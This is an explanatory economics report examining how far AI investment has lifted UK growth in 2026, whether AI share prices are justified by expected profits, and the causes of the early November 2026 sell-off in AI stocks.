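| Bailey | AI investment already helps the UK, and bigger gains may follow | May be too high | Losses could spread because AI investments are concentrated and intertwined | Prepare for shocks and test AI models more |
| The boom is sound: Warsh | Could stay well above its long-run average | Could fall if returns disappoint | A fall could slow the economy and raise unemployment | Study AI's effects while keeping inflation the priority |
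| A bubble is building: McNamee | Productivity gains are slow to appear | Far too high | The industry's problems may undermine the whole economy | Cut losses and protect the public |
| A fall is likely either way: Andersson and colleagues | Steady but unspectacular AI adoption in the euro area | Likely to fall at an unknown date | Through investment funds and closely linked stock markets | Prepare for a correction |
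| The gains go elsewhere: Lagarde and Lane | Europe is behind in AI investment | Not central to the argument | AI could trigger financial crises, according to Lagarde | International controls on AI, according to Lagarde |

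## Is AI investment lifting the UK economy?

AI investment is probably lifting the UK economy a little. Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the country produces, rose by about 1.8% between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published in early November, attributes just under a fifth of that growth to new AI-related business. That is about a third of 1% of GDP, or roughly £10 billion a year.

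The estimate supports Bailey's claim that AI is one reason activity has held up. But the estimate is rough, and it mostly reflects firms that build and install AI systems. There is much less evidence that the firms using those systems have become more productive.

### How AI spending reaches GDP

AI can raise GDP through spending on buildings and equipment, sales of AI services by British firms, and higher productivity at firms that use AI.

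A new data centre adds less to GDP than it costs to build, because statisticians subtract imports. For example, a £100 million project that uses £70 million of imported equipment adds £30 million.

That £30 million addition to GDP lasts only as long as the building work. If the firm finishes in a year and builds nothing afterwards, the project adds to growth in the first year and subtracts from it in the second. If it builds an identical data centre in the second year, GDP stays £30 million higher but doesn't rise again. Construction keeps adding to growth only if firms build more each year than they did the year before. A finished data centre still produces output, because its owner sells computing, but it needs few staff.

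The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, on 9 November 2026, that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small for what is set to be one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history because, as in the example, most of the money goes on imports. Furman's estimate rises to about 0.6% when it includes the stock market boom that accompanied the building.

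Sales of AI services usually involve fewer imports. A consultancy in Leeds that helps a bank choose and install an AI model mostly pays its own staff, though some of the fee may go to the American lab that made the model.

The effect on GDP also depends on the customer. If the customer is abroad, the fee is an export and GDP rises. If a British bank buys software it will use for years, the fee counts as investment and GDP rises too. But if a British law firm pays £1 million for a year's AI subscription and produces nothing extra, GDP doesn't change. The seller's contribution to GDP rises by £1 million, but the law firm's falls by the same amount, because statisticians subtract whatever a firm uses up from what it sells.

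Higher productivity could matter most in the long run, because it doesn't depend on spending more every year. But it raises GDP only if firms find customers for the extra output.

These channels overlap, so adding them together would count some money twice. If a British bank pays a British developer £1 million to write AI software, statisticians record that £1 million as both the developer's output and the bank's investment.

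### What Bailey meant by business services

In Zurich, Bailey most plausibly meant the sale of AI services when he spoke of business services. The Bank of England report that his interest-rate committee had issued a few days earlier makes the same argument at greater length. It attributes most of the recent strength in growth to business-to-business services, a group that includes computing firms, and links part of that strength to demand for AI.

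The Bank's staff think AI has contributed to the UK economy through the work of developing and installing it, and that the wider gains from using it have yet to appear on any significant scale. They have found little sign so far that lawyers and accountants are getting more done with AI, though the Zurich remark on its own could be taken to mean that.

Bailey had become more definite about AI over the year. In May he said that "AI may well ride to the rescue", but called its arrival in the productivity numbers "an open question" (Bruce, *BoE's Bailey says AI productivity boost may take time to emerge*, 2026). He added that AI models are now replaced after only three or four months, but that we can't tell from this how quickly productivity will respond. In August he told Bloomberg TV that Britain had a "different growth story" from the United States and needed AI and robotics to speed up its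 productivity growth, according to AJ Bell's *AI 'critical' for faster growth in UK economy, says BoE's Bailey*.

Both of those remarks were about the future. On 8 September, according to FXStreet (2026), Bailey said that recent data looked a bit stronger and that he didn't expect a recession, though activity was still weak by historical standards. He was speaking to the Institute of International Finance, an association of large financial firms, when he made the remarks on resilience and AI investment that Central Banking reported on 16 October. By November he was naming AI investment as a cause.

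Bailey (2026) returned to the subject of growth on 18 November in *The UK's regional growth*, a speech to the Institute of Economic Development's conference in London. National GDP figures don't show how far the new business from the AI boom has spread beyond the cities where computing firms cluster.

### British growth in 2026

Growth has been better than forecasters expected. In July, the IMF (2026) projected that the UK would grow by 1.0% in 2026. Reuters (2026) reported that the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, a London think tank, forecast 1.1% in the same month and described the first half of the year as "surprisingly resilient".

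The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026), Britain's official statistics agency, estimated on 12 November that GDP had grown by 0.7% in the third quarter, after 0.6% in the first and 0.5% in the second. Even with no growth in the fourth quarter, those figures imply growth of about 1.4% for 2026.

| Change on the previous quarter | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.5% | 0.7% |
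| GDP, as the Bank forecast it in July | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Services output | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Household spending | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Business investment | 1.8% | 0.4% |

Britain also did well compared with similar countries. In the third quarter Germany grew by 0.2% and Canada by 0.3%, Italy didn't grow and France shrank slightly. Among the G7 countries that had published figures, only the United States grew faster, at 0.8%. The European countries faced much the same rise in energy prices, so something else must have helped Britain.

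AI may be lifting growth through the computing industry. According to the ONS, output in computer programming and consultancy rose by 4.4% in the third quarter, and the industry has been the largest driver of GDP growth in 2026. Many of the firms with the biggest increases in sales do work related to AI and cloud computing. But the ONS finds it difficult to measure AI's contribution because of how it collects the data.

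AI doesn't explain all the growth in business services, though. Administrative and support services were another of the largest contributors in the third quarter, growing 4.1%. The main cause was a 6.6% rise in rental and leasing, which includes hiring out cars and machinery. The ONS doesn't connect that rise with AI.

### Spending on buildings and equipment

Business investment rose by nearly 5% in the first half of 2026, its fastest growth over two quarters since 2022. Local firms told the Bank of England's regional staff, called Agents, that AI-related spending was one of the reasons. Investment by information and communication firms also grew strongly. Utilities invested more as well, so AI does not explain the whole increase.

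Business investment growth then slowed to 0.4% in the third quarter, when the Bank had expected about 1%. Investment was 3.0% higher than a year earlier, according to the ONS. If both that figure and the strong first-half figures are right, investment fell by about 2% at the end of 2025, and a good part of the rise in early 2026 only reversed that fall.

Business investment is roughly a tenth of British GDP, so a 5% rise is worth about 0.5% of GDP before subtracting imports. If firms had spent the whole increase on AI and bought 70% of it from abroad, as in the example above, it would have added about 0.15% to GDP. The true effect is probably smaller, because firms spent much of the increase on other things.

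The construction figures show no sign of a boom large enough to lift the whole industry. Construction output fell by 0.7% in the third quarter, and new work fell by 1.6%. Private housing was the biggest drag, so data-centre building may well have grown while housebuilding shrank. Goods imports rose by 1.6%, mainly because of machinery and transport equipment, and chemicals. Imported servers would count as machinery, but so would much ordinary factory equipment.

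Furman estimated the effect of building data centres in the United States at 0.3%, and Britain has no close equivalent of that figure. The Bank's estimate of about a third of 1% is for the growth of firms that sell computing services. The two figures are similar by coincidence, and they don't show that Britain is getting as much from data centres as America is.

### How the Bank estimated AI's contribution

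Official statistics don't treat AI as a separate industry, so Bank of England staff added together the output of three existing ones. Computer programming and consultancy includes firms that advise others on choosing and setting up AI models, information services includes data centres, and publishing includes companies that develop AI agents and other software.

These industries were growing long before the AI boom, so the staff adjusted for their usual trend. For example, if the three industries normally added 0.1 percentage points to growth in a quarter and this year added 0.2, only the extra 0.1 would count as new AI activity. After this adjustment, the staff estimated that new AI activity accounted for just under a fifth of GDP growth since the start of 2026.

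The method leaves out AI-related work outside the three industries, such as wiring data centres and making electronic parts for them. It also counts any unusual growth within those industries as AI, even if it comes from a rush of orders for payroll software or cybersecurity. The first error understates AI's contribution and the second overstates it, and nobody knows which is larger.

Early GDP figures may also make AI's contribution look bigger than it is. The ONS relies heavily on firms' sales for its first estimates of services output, and assumes that their costs move roughly in line with sales. If an AI consultancy's sales doubled while its payments to American labs tripled, its contribution to GDP would grow more slowly than its sales. The law firm's £1 million subscription causes a similar problem, because the ONS may record the seller's new income well before the buyer's new cost.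 Statisticians correct for this later, when they match what each industry sells with what the others buy.

AI's share of growth also differs from the growth that AI caused, because the Bank's figure doesn't subtract the other work that AI projects displaced. Some programmers who now install AI systems would otherwise have been building ordinary websites or databases, and some of the money would have gone to other projects. Less work is displaced when the economy has workers and equipment to spare, and Bank staff think the economy is currently running about 1% below its potential. But skilled programmers may be harder to find than workers in general.

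If the estimate is right, AI directly accounts for only part of the improvement in the outlook. The Bank now expects GDP in the last quarter of 2026 to be about 2.2% higher than a year earlier, more than one percentage point above the scenarios it published in April. Just under a fifth of 2.2% is about 0.4 percentage points, so AI's direct contribution could be at most about two-fifths of the improvement, even if the Bank had allowed for no growth from AI in April. These numbers fit Bailey's description of AI as one reason among several.

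### Productivity at firms that use AI

British productivity has been growing faster than people thought, but most of the new evidence for this has nothing to do with AI. In September the ONS announced a better way to measure hours worked. It had relied on the Labour Force Survey, which fewer and fewer people answer. People on holiday are especially unlikely to reply, and the ONS had filled the gaps partly from their earlier answers, which probably made it look as if they were at work. The new method counts fewer hours, so the same output means higher productivity.

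The change roughly doubled the estimate of productivity growth between 2009 and 2024, from around 0.5% a year to nearly 1%. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so AI can't explain the growth in most of that period. The revision also didn't make Britain richer, because GDP stayed the same.

The figures since 2024 are more relevant. Using payroll records and other sources, Bank of England staff found that output per worker and output per job had recently been growing by around 1.5% a year, compared with the long-run trend of 1% that the interest-rate committee assumes. The ONS was due to publish its first quarterly figures using the new method on 17 November, and Bank staff expected them to show strong recent growth in output per hour too.

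To find out how much of this comes from AI, the Bank has used its Decision Maker Panel, a monthly survey of finance chiefs at British companies of all sizes that usually gets a little over 2,000 replies. The Bank has asked them to estimate how AI has affected their own firm's productivity and employment over the past three years, and what effect they expect over the next three.

On average, UK firms thought AI had raised productivity by around 0.5% over three years. That is 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024, or about a tenth of the recent growth in output per worker. Firms in other countries gave similar answers. Furman likewise describes the signs of productivity gains in the United States as "debatable and not large".

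These answers are informed guesses, because few firms can measure AI's effect separately from everything else they changed. A finance chief who approved a large AI budget may want to believe it worked. But staff who use a chatbot without telling anyone may be saving time their managers don't know about.

The same firms predict that AI will add about 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next three years, around five times the yearly gain they reported for the past. They expect roughly half of this to come from faster output growth and half from slower employment growth. Only the output part, a little under half a percentage point a year, would raise GDP directly. That would still be a large improvement for an economy that grew by 1.2% in 2025.

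Productivity growth across industries doesn't yet look much like an AI boom. If AI were behind the recent improvement, growth should have picked up most in the industries that use AI most. It has picked up among information and communication firms, but only to rates they had already reached before the pandemic. It has also picked up in shops, hotels and restaurants, where AI can do less of the work.

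Bank staff have a simpler explanation for most of the increase. In 2022 and 2023 workers were hard to find, so many firms kept more people than they needed. Since early 2024 they have hired fewer, and output has kept rising with fewer spare workers. A firm can do this only until it has none left.

A higher minimum wage and higher employers' taxes may have contributed to the rise in output per worker. If a restaurant group closes its quietest branch because the staff have become too expensive, its average output per worker goes up, even though nobody is working faster and the group serves fewer meals.

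### Slower hiring instead of dismissals

Firms have told the Bank of England's Agents that AI makes them less likely to hire people or replace those who leave, but so far not much more likely to dismiss anyone. The Agents gather this from conversations, without a random sample or a fixed question. In the Decision Maker Panel, which is more systematic, firms reported that AI's average effect on employment was close to zero.

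Both findings can be true. A firm with 100 employees might lose ten in a typical year. If AI lets it manage with 98, it can replace eight of the ten and dismiss nobody. A reduction of that size at a few firms would barely change the average across all firms, especially if others hired people to work on AI.

That firm's productivity rises by about 2% if it produces as much as before, but GDP doesn't rise until the two people it didn't hire find work elsewhere. The lack of hiring also hurts people outside the firm, such as graduates looking for a first job, who wouldn't be counted in redundancy figures.

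Firms may not always know why they are hiring less. The April 2025 increase in employers' taxes also discouraged hiring, and a manager could easily give AI as the reason for a decision that had more to do with cost. Recent data don't suggest that AI is causing a general jobs crisis in Britain. Unemployment was 4.7% in the three months to August, lower than the Bank had forecast, and recruiters reported stronger hiring in August and September.

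### Other reasons the economy held up

Household spending is the biggest rival explanation. The ONS reports that it was 1.8% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. Households account for about three-fifths of spending in the economy, so this rise added about 1.1 percentage points to GDP growth before subtracting imports, far more than the Bank's estimate for AI.

Households paid for part of their extra spending from savings. Between 11 August and 2 September, the Bank of England and the research firm NMG Consulting asked 6,118 people how their households had paid for extra spending as the cost of living rose. They had mostly saved less of their income or used existing savings. Incomes also grew a little in the first half of the year. Households can't run down their savings forever, which is one reason the Bank expects growth to slow in 2027.

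Foreign demand helped too. The economies of Britain's trading partners grew by 2.3% in the year to the second quarter, 0.4 percentage points more than the Bank had expected in July. British export volumes were 5.0% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier.

This explanation partly involves AI, because Bank staff attribute some of the world's growth to AI investment in the United States and exports of AI equipment from Asia. A British factory that sells cooling pumps to a data centre in Ohio benefits from the AI boom, but its sales don't appear in the Bank's AI estimate. The boom has also probably added a little to British inflation, because demand for memory chips has pushed up the price of goods from Asia.

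The Bank's staff also think the interest-rate rises of 2021 to 2023 may have stopped holding the economy back sooner than they expected. That would have helped firms and households with or without any link to AI. The help is unlikely to last much longer, because borrowing has become more expensive again since the war in the Middle East began.

Some of the resilience may turn out to be measurement error. The ONS first estimated growth in the second quarter of 2025 at 0.3% and now puts it at zero. Since 2000, it has revised its estimates of quarterly growth by an average of 0.27 percentage points, up or down, over the following three years. AI's estimated contribution to growth in 2026 is equivalent to about 0.12 percentage points a quarter, less than half the average revision.

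Business surveys give another reason for caution. The Bank's indicator, which combines several of them, pointed to growth of only 0.2% in the third quarter, compared with the official figure of 0.7%. Surveys often miss things, and a few fast-growing AI firms would hardly affect a survey that counts how many companies are doing better or worse. But the gap is too large to ignore. The ONS's *GDP first quarterly estimate, UK* (2026) gives 22 December as the date of the next GDP release.

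### The figures that would settle it

To test Bailey's claim properly, the ONS would need to ask computing firms how much of their income comes from AI, how much they pay to foreign suppliers and who their customers are. It could then subtract the imports and the subscriptions that merely move income from one British firm to another, leaving AI's direct contribution to GDP. The ONS's annual tables of what industries buy from each other will provide some of this information, but they usually take about two years to appear and have no separate line for AI.

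A better test of the productivity gains should come in February 2027, when the ONS plans to publish figures for individual industries using its new method. The most useful number will be output per hour in industries that buy a lot of AI, such as law, accountancy and finance. If it starts to grow faster there than in industries with similar labour costs but little use for AI, AI is probably contributing to the gains. If it grows at the same pace everywhere, leaner staffing after the pandemic remains the better explanation.

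Bank of England staff expect foreign demand and household spending to weaken, but think the boost from AI may last longer. If they are right, computing firms should keep growing in 2027 while the rest of the economy slows. If computing firms slow just as much, their growth in 2026 probably owed more to the general recovery than the Bank's estimate implies.

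## Are AI shares priced above what future profits can support?

AI shares are very expensive compared with the profits companies have made over the past decade, but less so compared with the profits analysts expect soon. Whether investors are overpaying depends mostly on whether those forecasts are right. The forecasts require several more years of very fast growth, which companies have achieved so far. Nobody can show that the shares cost too much, but even a small shortfall in profits could mean that investors have overpaid.

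### How expected profits become a share price

A share is a claim on whatever a company pays its owners in future. Money due later is worth less than the same amount today, because money received today can be invested in the meantime. If an investor wants a return of 8% a year, known as the discount rate, £108 due in a year is worth £100 now.

To value a share, the investor divides each future payment by one plus the discount rate, once for every year of waiting, and adds up the results:

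Price = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here D₁ is the payment to shareholders in the first year, D₂ the payment in the second, and r the discount rate. The payments come out of profit, though a growing company usually keeps some of its profit to reinvest. If the payments grow at a steady rate g forever, and g is lower than r, the formula becomes much shorter:

Price = D₁/(r − g)

Suppose a company will pay shareholders £4 a share next year and investors want a return of 8% a year. The share is worth £50 if the payments never grow, £100 if they grow by 4% a year forever and £200 if they grow by 6%. Two investors who expect the same payment next year can therefore disagree by a factor of two about the price if one expects 4% growth and the other expects 6%.

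No company can grow faster than the economy forever. Investors in AI companies have to guess how long the fast growth will last and what will follow it, and much of the share price can depend on profits in years that nobody can forecast well.

The price also falls if investors want a higher return, as in the ECB economists' example. If they want 9% instead of 8%, the share with 4% growth is worth £80 instead of £100. Higher interest rates can therefore lower AI share prices even if nobody has changed their mind about AI.

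### What a five-year delay costs

Bailey used electricity to illustrate his warning about late returns, which can also be expressed in numbers. Suppose investors expect AI to bring a company's shareholders £8 a share every year forever, starting next year. At a discount rate of 8%, that income is worth £100 a share today.

If the payments start five years later than investors expected, the share is worth only £100/1.08⁵ today, or about £68, even though each payment is still £8 and they still continue forever. That is a loss of 32%. The loss would be 22% at a discount rate of 5%, and 38% at 10%.

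Most large companies would lose less than this, because AI is only part of their business. Amazon sells groceries and Alphabet sells advertising whether or not AI pays off on time. If AI accounts for 40% of a company's share price, a five-year delay would cut the price by about 13%. A company that sells only AI models would lose the full 32%, and might also have to raise more money to survive the delay.

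This calculation applies only if investors expected the profits to arrive on time. If they had already allowed for a five-year wait, the share would have cost £68 from the start.

### Rivals whose prices add up to too much

Bailey's remark that investors price everyone as a winner concerns the companies' combined value. Suppose the future profits from selling AI to offices are worth £100 billion today, and everyone agrees on that figure. If five companies compete for the market and investors price each as if it will win 40% of those profits, the five are valued at £200 billion in total, twice what the profits are worth.

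Each company then costs £40 billion and the five together £200 billion, which implies a combined market share of 200%. Because they can win only 100% between them, the group is worth half its price, even though investors forecast the size of the market correctly.

The prices would be right if the market turned out to be twice as big, which is a real possibility with a new technology. An analyst therefore can't find this mistake by looking at one company at a time. The analyst would have to add up the sales investors expect from every rival and compare the total with a separate forecast for the whole market.

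That total shouldn't include suppliers, because they and the companies they supply can all profit from the same customer. When an office worker pays for an AI assistant, some of the money goes to the lab that made the model, some to the cloud company that runs it and some to the chipmaker.

Circular financing makes the size of the AI market harder to judge. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion before any outside customer has paid for AI. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) warns that such deals make underlying demand "hard to gauge". Forecasts based on those sales could be too high for the whole industry, whether or not investors have picked the right companies.

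### Prices compared with expected profits

The most common way to judge a share price is to divide it by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next twelve months. In early October 2025 the median AI share cost 31 times expected profits, compared with 19 times for the S&P 500, according to Bank of England staff.

The gap between 31 and 19 gives a rough idea of how much extra growth investors were paying for. If an AI share also costs 19 times expected profits in five years' time, its profits would have to grow about 10 percentage points a year faster than the average company's until then to give buyers the same return as an average share. That would be hard for an ordinary company, but the leading AI companies' profits have recently grown much faster than that.

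American shares have since become cheaper on this measure. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, describes the US Federal Reserve's financial stability report of 13 November. The Fed found that the ratio had fallen over the past year because expected profits had risen, though it was still above its historical median. The ratio can fall while prices rise if expected profits rise faster. For example, if a share rises from £100 to £120 and its expected profit rises from £5 to £6.50, the ratio drops from 20 to about 18.5.

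This is good evidence that prices have not simply become detached from profits. But the measure can't be used to test whether the profit forecasts are sensible, because it is calculated from them, and an overoptimistic forecast makes a share look cheap. The ECB describes the expectations behind current prices as "very ambitious".

The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) sets out what must happen for future profits to support AI share prices. AI companies need enough chips, electricity and water for their data centres, and much of the chip supply chain is concentrated in East Asia. AI also has to do complicated work reliably at a price customers will pay. Longer tasks use more tokens, so an AI agent could do the job well and still be too expensive for everyday use.

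Investors also have to keep providing money. The forecasts for different companies could all be wrong at once, because the hyperscalers' spending is the chipmakers' income, and the labs rely on the data centres that this spending pays for. Owning shares in ten AI companies therefore spreads the risk less than it seems.

### Prices compared with past profits

The cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio, or CAPE, compares share prices with average profits over the past ten years, so it doesn't rely on forecasts. In autumn 2025 it was 39.56 for the S&P 500, close to its dot-com peak of 44, according to *AI’s bubble watch*, a note from the investment research firm Edison Group.

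Averaging profits over ten years smooths out booms and recessions, but the average is a poor guide to a company that has just changed completely. Nvidia's profit in the year to January 2026 was nearly five times its average over the ten years to that date. A share price of 30 times the latest profit would therefore be well over 100 times the average. CAPE can make the fastest-growing companies look more expensive than they are.

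Investors also compare shares with government bonds using the equity risk premium, the extra yearly return they expect for owning shares instead of a safe asset. To estimate it, analysts divide 1 by CAPE to get a yield, then subtract what government bonds pay after inflation. A CAPE of 40 gives a yield of 2.5%, so if bonds pay 2% after inflation, the premium is half a percentage point.

The Bank of England found in June that this excess yield was falling towards levels last seen in the dot-com bubble. In November, the Fed found that the equity premium was near the bottom of its historical range. This is partly because government bonds now pay more, which narrows the gap even if share prices stay the same.

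Two of the Bank's other results are harder to dismiss. The excess yield was still very low by historical standards when its staff used the profits analysts expect over the next three years instead of past profits. The CAPE version of the yield was around its lowest since 2007 even when they removed the 30 shares most affected by AI. American shares are therefore expensive in general, and enthusiasm for AI companies can't be the whole explanation.

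Concentration in the stock market affects how much it would matter if investors had overpriced AI shares, but it doesn't show whether they have. In autumn 2025 the five largest companies made up 30% of the S&P 500, the highest proportion in 50 years. By June 2026 AI companies made up about half of the index, up from about a quarter in 2022. The Bank used the June 2026 members of the index for every date, so the 2022 figure leaves out companies that had since dropped out.

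The S&P 500 in turn accounts for about half the value of the world's listed shares, so American AI companies make up roughly a quarter of the global total.

### The comparison with 2000 and 2007

| S&P 500 measure | 2000 peak | 2007 peak | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price to expected profits | About 25 | About 15 | 19 in October 2025; the ratio fell over the following year |
| Cyclically adjusted ratio (CAPE) | 44 | About 27 | 39.56 in autumn 2025 |
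| CAPE yield minus bond yield | Negative | Low but positive | Close to dot-com levels in June 2026 |
| Share of the five largest companies | Below 30% | Below 30% | 30% in autumn 2025 |

The boom looks more like 2000 when investors compare share prices with past profits than when they compare them with expected profits. Bonds were also a better alternative to shares in 2000 than they are now. Inflation-protected US government bonds, a safe investment, yielded about 4% then, more than shares did at the market's peak.

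Shareholders who pay such prices can do badly even when the company does well, as happened with the network equipment maker Cisco. In March 2000 it was briefly the most valuable company in the world, priced at well over 100 times its annual profit. Its sales had tripled by 2025, but its share price did not return to its 2000 peak until December of that year. The median AI share, at 31 times expected profits, needs far less growth than Cisco did to justify its price, though some AI companies cost much more than the median.

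Data-centre investment may soon be growing faster than telecoms investment did in the 1990s, according to the Fed's report. The hyperscalers have paid for much more of their investment from their own cash than the telecoms companies could. This makes them less likely to go bankrupt, but shares in a company that survives for decades can still be a bad investment, as Cisco's shareholders found.

A low ratio of share prices to expected profits didn't protect investors in 2007. Shares cost only about 15 times expected profits that October, and the S&P 500 then fell by 57% in seventeen months. Trouble in housing and bank lending destroyed the profits that had made shares look reasonably priced. Today's lower ratio is therefore weak evidence that shares are safe.

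The Bank's view has changed little over the past year. In the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025), the committee said share prices looked stretched on several measures. Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reported that by early November 2026 the committee thought the chance of several linked shocks had risen.

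The Bank's next *Financial Stability Report* came out on 26 November, after AI shares had fallen. It still found valuations high and heavily dependent on AI producing the expected profits, according to 中财网's *英国央行警示AI借贷激增加剧全球金融风险* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial news site.

### What the companies earn now

Nvidia's accounts are the strongest evidence that the rise in AI share prices has some basis in profits. The company's annual profit grew about thirtyfold, from about $4 billion in the year to January 2023 to about $120 billion in the year to January 2026, while its share price has risen roughly twentyfold since 2022.

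A shareholder who pays 30 times profit is counting on decades of income, but the hyperscalers can cut their chip orders within a year or two.

The hyperscalers are also very profitable. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft made a combined profit of about $370 billion in their 2025 financial years, up from about $310 billion the year before. Most of this came from advertising, shopping, ordinary software and cloud computing. The companies can therefore afford to lose a lot of money on AI, but their profits aren't evidence that AI is a good investment.

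Some of the profit also comes from rising AI valuations. Amazon's results for the third quarter of 2025 included a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion that came from its investment in Anthropic, not from customers. If Anthropic's value fell, Amazon would have to report a loss on its stake.

The labs' sales are better evidence of demand. OpenAI ended 2025 with sales running at more than $20 billion a year, and Anthropic reached $14 billion a year in February 2026. By August the two together were selling tokens at a rate of more than $100 billion a year, according to reports Warsh cited. These figures are a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year, not total sales over the past twelve months.

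Sales growth on this scale is very rare and is strong evidence that customers want AI, but it doesn't show whether the labs cover their costs, which is McNamee's question.

The Bank of England reported in July that free cash flow, the cash a company has left after paying for its investments, was falling at the five largest AI hyperscalers and that analysts expected it to fall further. Profits can keep rising at the same time, because accountants spread the cost of a chip over the years in which the company expects to use it.

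A $60 billion purchase of chips reduces annual profit by $10 billion if the cost is spread over six years, but by $20 billion if it is spread over three. At the start of 2025 Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was moving so fast. At about the same time, Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years. Both estimates can be right only if the two companies use their servers quite differently.

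### What the spending has to earn

A rough estimate of the profit that would justify the spending needs only a few assumptions. Take $100 billion of capital spending, and suppose that:

- $60 billion goes on chips and servers that last five years, and $40 billion on buildings and power equipment that last twenty;
- investors want 8% a year before tax;
- income starts a year after the spending and stays level for as long as the equipment lasts;
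- the equipment has no resale value at the end.

The chips must then bring in about $15 billion a year after electricity, staff and other running costs, and the buildings about $4 billion, for a total of $19 billion. About $14 billion of that covers the cost of the equipment as it wears out, so the profit in the company's accounts would average about $5 billion a year over the first five years.

The life of the chips matters more than any other assumption here:

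| Chips last | Income needed each year, after running costs, for $100 billion of spending |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $27 billion |
| 5 years | $19 billion |
| 8 years | $15 billion |

Evidence on how long chips last is mixed. The Bank of England notes that shortages have kept older chips in demand, which supports the longer estimates, but that rapid improvements could make chips obsolete sooner. If chips last eight years, companies need a little over half the income they would need if chips lasted three.

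In July, analysts expected the hyperscalers to spend more than $1 trillion in 2028. On the five-year assumption, that year's spending would have to bring in about $190 billion a year after running costs. If those costs take half of sales, the hyperscalers would need about $380 billion of extra sales a year. The figure for AI alone would be lower, because some of the spending goes on other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

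If the companies spent $1 trillion every year for five years, they would need sales of about $1.9 trillion a year, or roughly 1.5% of world output. Sales that large are possible. If AI raised world output by 3%, customers could pay that much and still keep half of the gain. If AI raised it by only 1%, they would pay more than they gained.

The labs complicate the comparison with current sales, because a lab that rents computing from a hyperscaler has to earn enough from its customers to cover the rent and its researchers' pay and still make some profit. The hyperscalers also earn money from AI they don't sell separately, for instance when it improves the choice of adverts on a social network.

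Delay reduces the value of chips much more than the value of the everlasting profits in the earlier calculation. If customers arrive two years late, a chip that lasts five years has only three useful years left. At an 8% discount rate, the income from those three years is worth about 45% less than the company expected from all five. The building will still be usable when demand catches up, but the chips inside may be out of date. Lenders would also notice the delay. The Bank warned in November that the companies' financing commitments could come under strain if people lowered their expectations of AI revenue, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

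### Why expensive shares can keep rising

In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed asset prices too high. The S&P 500 was already expensive compared with past profits, but it doubled by March 2000. Even at its lowest point after the crash, in October 2002, the index was slightly higher than on the day he spoke.

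Greenspan's concern was sensible, but an investor who sold because of it gained very little. A high ratio means a share is expensive compared with profits, but it doesn't show when buyers will lose confidence. Rising prices can also attract people who buy mainly because prices have been rising. The Bank of England thinks money from small investors may have added to this momentum in 2026.

A high ratio can also return to normal without a crash if profits catch up while the price stays flat. Shareholders would have earned less than they could have elsewhere, but people wouldn't call that a bubble bursting.

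Records of CAPE go back to 1881, only about fourteen separate decades, and before this boom it had been above 40 only once, around 2000. One earlier case is not enough to estimate how long prices this high usually last.

In its October 2025 record, the committee said that the risk of a sharp fall had increased. The S&P 500 then rose by about 10% between December 2025 and late June 2026, and an index of semiconductor companies rose by 97% in the first half of 2026. Investors who sold chipmakers' shares because of the warning and stayed out would have missed that rise. But the committee wanted banks and funds to prepare for a fall, which they can do without knowing when it will come.

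### Results that would count against each side

A further rise or a fall in AI shares wouldn't prove whether they had been cheap or overpriced. Higher interest rates, for example, could cause a fall. Company accounts over the next two or three years will be better evidence.

People who think the shares are overpriced should change their minds if the hyperscalers' free cash flow recovers while they are still investing heavily. A sudden cut in spending would make free cash flow recover too, but that would suggest the shares are overpriced. The labs would also need to make a profit after training costs, from customers whose spending wasn't funded by their suppliers. If several rival labs all reached the sales that investors now expect, Bailey's worry about pricing everyone as a winner would also prove wrong.

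The case that the prices are justified would weaken if analysts cut their profit forecasts two years in a row while the companies kept building. It would also weaken if the rent that customers pay for three-year-old chips collapsed, because companies would then have to recover most of their spending much faster. Slow growth in the labs' sales would be harder to interpret. If the labs were selling many more tokens at much lower prices, customers could be getting more from AI than ever while shareholders got less.

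## What caused the sell-off of early November 2026?

Investors sold AI shares in early November mainly because they feared that companies would build fewer data centres. Problems with data-centre companies' debt had already given them a financial reason to think so, and the US midterm elections of 3 November added a political one. The fall looks more like an ordinary correction than a bursting bubble, though prices fell again later in the month.

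### From the election to the rebound

On Monday 2 November, the day before the elections, the S&P 500 closed at 7,541.40. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, closed at 25,164.32. It had already lost 5.2% in October, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech sell-off offsets industrial gains* (2026).

Democrats won both houses of Congress on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the S&P 500 had its best day in three months, but AI chipmakers missed out on the rally. Associated Press' *AI stocks keep falling, as oil prices and bond yields steady* (2026) reports that the selling spread through Asia on Thursday before Wall Street opened. The South Korean memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics fell 9.4% and 7.6%, and Japan's Advantest, which makes chip-testing equipment, fell 15%.

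The S&P 500 then fell by 4.4%, its worst day since President Trump's tariff announcement in April 2025. According to the Associated Press's *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026), the Nasdaq ended the day 11.9% below its October record, which investors call a correction because the fall was more than 10%.

| Date | S&P 500 | Nasdaq | AI-related shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 November | −0.5% | −1.1% | Technology companies in the S&P 500 −2.7% |
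| Wednesday 4 November | +1.6% | +1.4% | AI chipmakers fell |
| Thursday 5 November | −4.4% | −5.5% | AMD (chips) −17.3%, CoreWeave (rents out AI chips) −9.8%, Nvidia −9.3%, GE Vernova (power equipment) −7.5% |
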